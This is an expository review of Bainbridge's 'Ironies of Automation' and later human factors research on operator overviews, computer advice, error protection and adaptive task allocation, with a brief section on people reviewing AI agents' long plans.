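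In her 1998 chapter, Bainbridge described how paging between screens can strain an operator's memory. The operator may have to remember a value from one screen while calling up an unfamiliar second screen and searching it for another value, which may take about 25 seconds. From laboratory data on short-term memory, she estimated that the operator may have forgotten the first value 30% of the time. The figure is only illustrative, because she was applying a memory experiment to a very different setting. Her solution was to provide enough display area to show everything the operator needs for one piece of thinking at once.

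### Whether an overview can simply be displayed

Bainbridge speculated that operators might learn less about a process if its display were so clear that they could take it in without thinking. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. She accepted that a highly compatible display always supports rapid reactions, but questioned whether it also helps people acquire the knowledge and thinking skills they need in abnormal conditions.

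Studies of air traffic controllers that she described later provide some indirect support. Bisseret asked controllers what they remembered about their aircraft after an hour of work, and the experienced ones recalled 33 items on average. They remembered aircraft in relation to each other, for example as pairs flying towards the same point. They most often recalled the items they considered first when checking for possible collisions. In a study by Sperandio, controllers remembered most about aircraft for which they had chosen an action but not yet taken it. Bainbridge inferred that people retain the results of their thinking about the task, not simply the raw data. But she does not describe either study as comparing different displays, so they cannot show that an easier display teaches people less.

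In the same chapter, Bainbridge wrote that it was "not yet known" whether operators could get an overview directly from a suitable display, or could develop one only by actively understanding and planning the task, with a good display as an aid. She still recommended a permanent overview display wherever operators cannot see all the data for the task at once. She has since taken the firmer position that displaying an overview is not sufficient, because people build and organise it through their own thinking about the task.

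Bainbridge was also wary of separate displays for each mental function, such as diagnosis, prediction or planning, because they could make the overview harder to build. A pilot who sees an engine-oil warning has to work out what is wrong, what will happen next, which goals matter most and where the aircraft could land, and each answer affects the others. People also switch between tasks. A military pilot in one of the studies she cites switched among five main tasks during a descent, and a team of three nuclear plant operators might work on nine or ten goals at once. With a display for each task, they would have to change screens at every switch and perhaps adjust to different codes. Bainbridge did not report a test of whether separate displays make the overview harder to build.

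The overview is central to Bainbridge's disagreement with Rasmussen. Strauch suggests that Rasmussen's work was perhaps the greatest influence on *Ironies of Automation*, and describes Bainbridge as expanding on it. She has objected strongly, saying that for most of her working life she was well known for criticising Rasmussen's ideas. She thinks his models are too close to an engineer's description of inputs and outputs, and leave out how people build an overview, look for the information they need and think ahead.

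The 1983 paper largely supports Bainbridge. Strauch quotes her remark about the change between "knowledge-based thinking" and reflex reaction as a reference to Rasmussen's categories. She was referring to them, but to point out a difficulty in using them to design displays. She did cite several of Rasmussen's publications and adopt some of his terms, so it is easy to see why Strauch linked her work to his.

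### Plans that AI agents submit for approval

Friedrichsen, a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's advice on monitoring to people who supervise AI agents in *AI and the ironies of automation*. He describes agents that first write a plan, which a person either approves or sends back with corrections. These plans are often more than 50 or 100 lines long, and sometimes several hundred, with detailed explanations in a completely confident tone.

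Most of an agent's plans are fine, which makes the occasional mistake harder to find. In Friedrichsen's example, an agent concludes somewhere after line 123 that 2 is bigger than 3 and that it should therefore do something critical. He does not blame a reviewer who misses this. He thinks a long, confidently worded plan is probably the worst possible interface for someone who has to catch rare errors.

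He argues this from experience, using an invented example, and does not measure how many errors reviewers miss. He acknowledges that office work seldom requires the split-second reactions needed in a plant control room. But he says reviewers may still have to decide quickly and under stress because companies expect AI to increase output.

Bainbridge's alarms would be hard to adapt to this job. A plant alarm compares a reading with a known limit, but a step in a plan usually has none. A program that could reliably recognise a bad step could also send the plan back before anyone reviewed it, much as a computer that can generate target values can do its own monitoring. Her rule against paging is easier to apply, because a designer could show each critical step beside the reasons for it. Friedrichsen does not say what a better interface would look like, but suggests asking the people who design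 control stations for industrial plants.

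## Computer support that keeps the operator deciding

Alarms and displays can help an operator who monitors an automatic system, but the operator is still out of the loop. In the last part of *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge considers instead how a computer could help an operator who keeps on-line control of the process. Dellner had already listed the ways people might intervene in a computer's decisions. Bainbridge looked at how a computer might intervene in a person's decisions, by giving advice, counteracting errors, improving displays or taking on work when the operator has too much to do.

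### The trouble with the Fitts list

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors engineering, compared people and machines to decide which functions each should perform. His comparison became known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer using it assigns each function to a person or a machine, whichever does it better.

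Bainbridge agreed with Wiener and Curry, and with Rouse, that this was no longer enough. The list leaves out how the person and the computer will work together, and what the operator needs to stay skilled and motivated. If the machine takes the easy parts of a job, the difficult parts can become harder. Bainbridge's 1998 chapter gives an example from air traffic control, where controllers wrote the details of each aircraft on a paper strip. A designer might have a printer do this to save effort. But if controllers use the time spent writing to think about how the new aircraft fits with the others, the printer takes away that thinking time.

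Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, similarly object to what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a designer can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else. This generally holds only if the parts of the system don't interact. They write that Bainbridge did not address the principle explicitly. She didn't use the term, but her complaint that the Fitts list leaves out the integration of people and computers comes very close to the same objection.

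Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems because some products are not valuable enough to justify automating every mode of operation, and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. She therefore thought designers needed to develop better ways for people and computers to work together.

### Advice

Bainbridge saw no reason to use a person simply to carry out a computer's instructions, since the computer could operate a more reliable mechanism instead. Advice leaves more for the operator to decide. She cited Thompson's list of four things a computer could advise on: what is causing a problem, which problems matter most, what actions are available, and how to carry them out.

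Bainbridge thought operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less coherently than those who work out what to do themselves. Following advice also gives operators no practice in being "intelligent", which would matter if the advice were ever missing or wrong. She does not cite an experiment that measured these effects.

A study by Amalberti that Bainbridge described in 1998 shows how an operator's own plan can help. Four novice military pilots and four experts planned a mission and flew it in a high-fidelity simulator, where radar detected them. Some of the novices had slowed down beforehand because the only response to detection they knew was to accelerate. Accelerating took them off course, and they then made a series of short-term decisions with no time to consider the wider effects. The experts had planned how to recover from a deviation as well as how to respond to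 the radar, so they soon got back on course. The study compared levels of experience and did not test computer advice, but advice only on how to respond to the radar would not have shown the novices how to return to their plan.

Advice about causes may be more useful, because people under pressure consider few explanations. When Amalberti asked pilots to diagnose faults, they gave only one or two explanations in 80% of their responses. One problem involved an aircraft that was unstable in the climb because the crew had forgotten to retract the landing gear during an engine fire at take-off. Most of the pilots' suggestions concerned the climb or general problems with the aircraft. Amalberti thought that once the phase of flight changed, pilots found it harder to draw on what they knew about the previous phase. A computer could suggest causes from the earlier phase and leave the pilots to choose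 between them, though Bainbridge does not report a test of such an aid.

The wording of advice also matters. In 1983 Bainbridge mentioned problems with displaying procedures efficiently but did not describe them. In a later chapter, she explained that manual writers often describe what each action does, which leaves readers to search for the one they need. She recommended starting from the goal: "if you want to achieve this, then do this". She also recommended giving the reason for each action, because people who don't know it have no reference point for correcting the problem if something goes wrong.

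### Expert systems and office AI

An expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem, can advise the operator. In 1990, at a workshop in Hungary, Bainbridge gave a paper called "Will expert systems solve the operator's problems?". She describes it as applying the ironies to "cognitive automation", in which a computer replaces the person who plans, diagnoses and makes decisions, whereas control automation replaces the person who operates the controls.

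Bainbridge wrote in her 1998 chapter that operators who have to take over decisions need time to build an overview, just as those who take over the controls do. She wanted designers to allow for this delay and to let operators practise building an overview, either by leaving them some of the work or through refresher training.

More recently, Bainbridge has said that some of the same concerns apply to AI that takes over cognitive parts of office jobs. She thinks people are introducing it with a lot of enthusiasm and little thought for its wider effects. She calls her 1990 paper primitive in many ways, but says it warned of problems.

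### Protection against errors

Protection against human error ranges from simple hardware interlocks, which block an action in unsafe conditions, to complex computation while the process runs. Unless a task requires a specific sequence of operations, Bainbridge wanted these systems to check the effects of the operator's actions rather than each step. A limit on the temperature in a vessel, for example, works however the operator heats it. A check on each step would have to assume a particular method and could block another that was just as safe.

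Operators need this freedom because they change their methods as their workload changes. Bainbridge describes Sperandio's study of air traffic controllers guiding aircraft towards an airport. They treated aircraft individually when there were three or fewer, but when there were eight or more they sent them all to a holding stack, from which each could enter the airport in the same way. The stack took less thought per aircraft, and expert controllers began to switch to it at lower workloads. A protection system that allowed only the individual method would have prevented controllers from using the stack when they were busiest.

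Under manual control, people often see the results of their actions within seconds and can correct their own mistakes. Wiener and Curry gave examples of people making the same kinds of error when they set up and monitored automatic equipment without adequate feedback. Bainbridge suggested that designers should perhaps build in this feedback. She also cited advice by Kreifeldt and McCarthy on displays for operators who are interrupted partway through a sequence. These displays might help because, as she wrote in a later chapter, an interruption can make people lose their overview completely.

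Rouse suggested that a computer could monitor the operator's eye movements to check that they were scanning the instruments properly and had not developed tunnel vision. Bainbridge includes the idea without criticism, but it doesn't fit well with her rule, because the computer would be checking how operators look for information, and experienced operators may have good reasons to look in different places.

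### When the computer should take over work

A computer can reduce an operator's workload by simplifying decisions or making some of them itself. Bainbridge found the evidence on this complicated. In a study Ephrath reported in 1980, computer aiding made performance worse. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that overall performance was better with manual control on a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that aiding is best used when workload is high.

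The effect of computer support also depends on the kind of workload. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when the environment was abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. In aircraft emergencies, pilots with an autopilot reported more planning. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed them from moment-to-moment control to think about other things. Because these are self-reports, they may not accurately reflect how much the pilots planned.

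The computer then needs a rule for when to help. Moving tasks between person and computer during operation is called adaptive allocation, and Chu and Rouse (1979) based theirs on the number of tasks waiting for the operator. The computer took over decision making once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling manually, but only after three had built up if an autopilot was in control. The higher threshold makes sense because the autopilot leaves the operator more time for other tasks. Bainbridge gives these thresholds but does not say how much the arrangement improved performance.

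The number of waiting tasks is easy to count but may be a poor measure of workload, as Sperandio's work on air traffic controllers shows. Controllers spent 18% of their time on the radio when they had one aircraft. If each aircraft took the same amount of time, nine would have required an impossible 162%. With nine, the controllers spent 87% of their time on the radio, because they paused less, left out unimportant information and dealt with more in each conversation. A computer that counted only aircraft would have overestimated their radio work.

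Rouse thought that more sophisticated methods would work only if a computer could calculate the operator's workload in real time. Bainbridge joked that helping people with limited capacity had pushed computers to the limit of their own capacity, but she expected computers to become powerful enough. Even with faster computers, designers still have to decide what to measure.

People may also refuse help when designers expect them to want it. Sinaiko observed that operators let the computer make most of the assignments when their load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Designers who assume that busy operators will accept help may add to the workload when it is already heavy. Distrust of the computer can have the same effect, according to work by Moray and colleagues that Bainbridge later cited.

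Operators could decide for themselves when to hand over work. The military pilots in another of Amalberti's studies made sure they were in a safe mode of flight before starting a long task. Before analysing the radar display, for example, they checked that the autopilot was in the right mode. They were also less likely to switch tasks when the work was demanding and risky. A computer that reassigns tasks whenever a queue reaches a certain length could interrupt this planning. But an operator who is already overloaded may not have time to ask for help, so an automatic rule could still be useful.

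### Decisions the operator can follow

Bainbridge agreed with Enstrom and Rouse that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise the same problems arise as in human teams that have not agreed who is responsible for what.

Bainbridge said that when operators must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, and work at a pace they can keep up with, even if this is not the most technically efficient approach. Operators who disagree with a decision could then trace the steps that led to it and see how far they agree, instead of only being able to accept or reject the result.

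Slowing the computer down to meet this requirement gives up some of the advantage for which designers installed it, and the loss could be large. Bainbridge did not say how much efficiency designers should be willing to lose. Her requirement applies only where the operator has to check the details, so designers can avoid this loss by automating a decision fully and not claiming that anyone is checking it.

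An explanation alone would not meet Bainbridge's requirement. Users can read the reasons in the long plans that Friedrichsen's AI agents produce, but to follow them properly, users would have to slow the agents down or split up the agents' work.

### Experiments on keeping people involved

Later experiments support Bainbridge's view that operators need to take part in decisions. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system and studied what happened after it failed. They measured situation awareness, which is close to what Bainbridge calls the overview, and found that low awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. The level of control people kept was a major factor in limiting the loss of awareness. They concluded that people probably lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to receiving it passively.

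This fits Bainbridge's account of how people build an overview, and suggests that advice can leave them out of the loop even when they remain responsible for the outcome. But the finding is about decision time, and slower decisions are not necessarily worse.

Designers can vary how much control people keep over a task, rather than giving the whole task to either the person or the computer, as the Fitts list does. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several levels of shared control in a dynamic task. Its premise was that intermediate levels could keep operators involved and so reduce the problems they have when automation fails.

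Another approach is to automate a task but return it to the operator now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants monitored an automated engine-status task for failures while they carried out a tracking task and managed the fuel. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after which it was automated again. In another group, whether participants got the task back depended on how well they had been monitoring. Both methods improved monitoring.

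The result gives some support to Bainbridge's proposal of hands-on control in each shift, because it suggests that manual work may help people notice failures as well as maintain their skills. The fixed ten-minute period is attractive because it worked without measuring each person's performance. But the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it can't show whether brief periods of manual work preserve a skill over months or years.

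Chu and Rouse's computer took work away from busy operators, while Parasuraman and colleagues gave some back to people who had been monitoring. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* combines these aims by proposing that adaptive automation should keep workload within a suitable range. The automation would do less in quiet periods, because having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much. The chapter cites studies in which adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness, reduced workload and kept skills from deteriorating.

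Returning a task to the operator too suddenly could also cause problems. Ephrath and Young noted that people take time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to do it. If operators need 15 to 30 minutes to build an overview of a complex process, a ten-minute turn at the controls may end before they have one. The engine task was much narrower than running a plant, so a plant would probably need longer turns or some warning before each one.

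### Human variability

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to control variation in how people work, but that these solutions would rarely work without that variation. Conditions on the job always differ from what designers imagined, and people adapt to make up the difference. Attempts to suppress this variation may therefore increase the need for it.

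Their clearest example comes from a study by Cook and Woods of new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The staff could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the display as supplied, and the equipment was useful only because they worked around its design. Before each operation, technicians connected the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and assigned the channels to a particular window on the screen. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again every time.

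Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise designs that accept only a fixed set of responses, such as menus. If the machine does not recognise a response, it may do nothing, return to a default state or malfunction. Designers therefore have to treat the user as another machine that interprets outputs and replies to them in expected ways. An advice system has the same problem if it offers three actions and the operator must choose one of them. The operator still decides, but cannot use a fourth action that the designers did not think of.

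Much of Hollnagel and Dekker's argument supports Bainbridge. She wanted error protection to leave operators free to choose their method, and her irony about training operators to follow instructions resembles their description of an imaginary worker whom designers expect to be mostly compliant, and creative when necessary. Their criticism applies better to some of the ideas she reviewed, such as checking operators' eye movements or using a fixed queue length to decide when they need help. Both require designers to assume in advance how a competent person works.

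But variation can also be harmful, as when Enbridge's staff departed from the ten-minute rule. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that organisations should keep variation within acceptable limits, but don't explain how to set them for a particular plant. Bainbridge's rule is at least a partial answer, because designers can limit dangerous effects without prescribing every action. Her rule would not have been enough at Enbridge, where the operators did not recognise the effects they were seeing.

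Hollnagel and Dekker would start by learning how people actually do the work. They suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way and "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make the system work. Designers could ask operators the same questions about a computer aid, to find out whether they use its advice or have to work around it.
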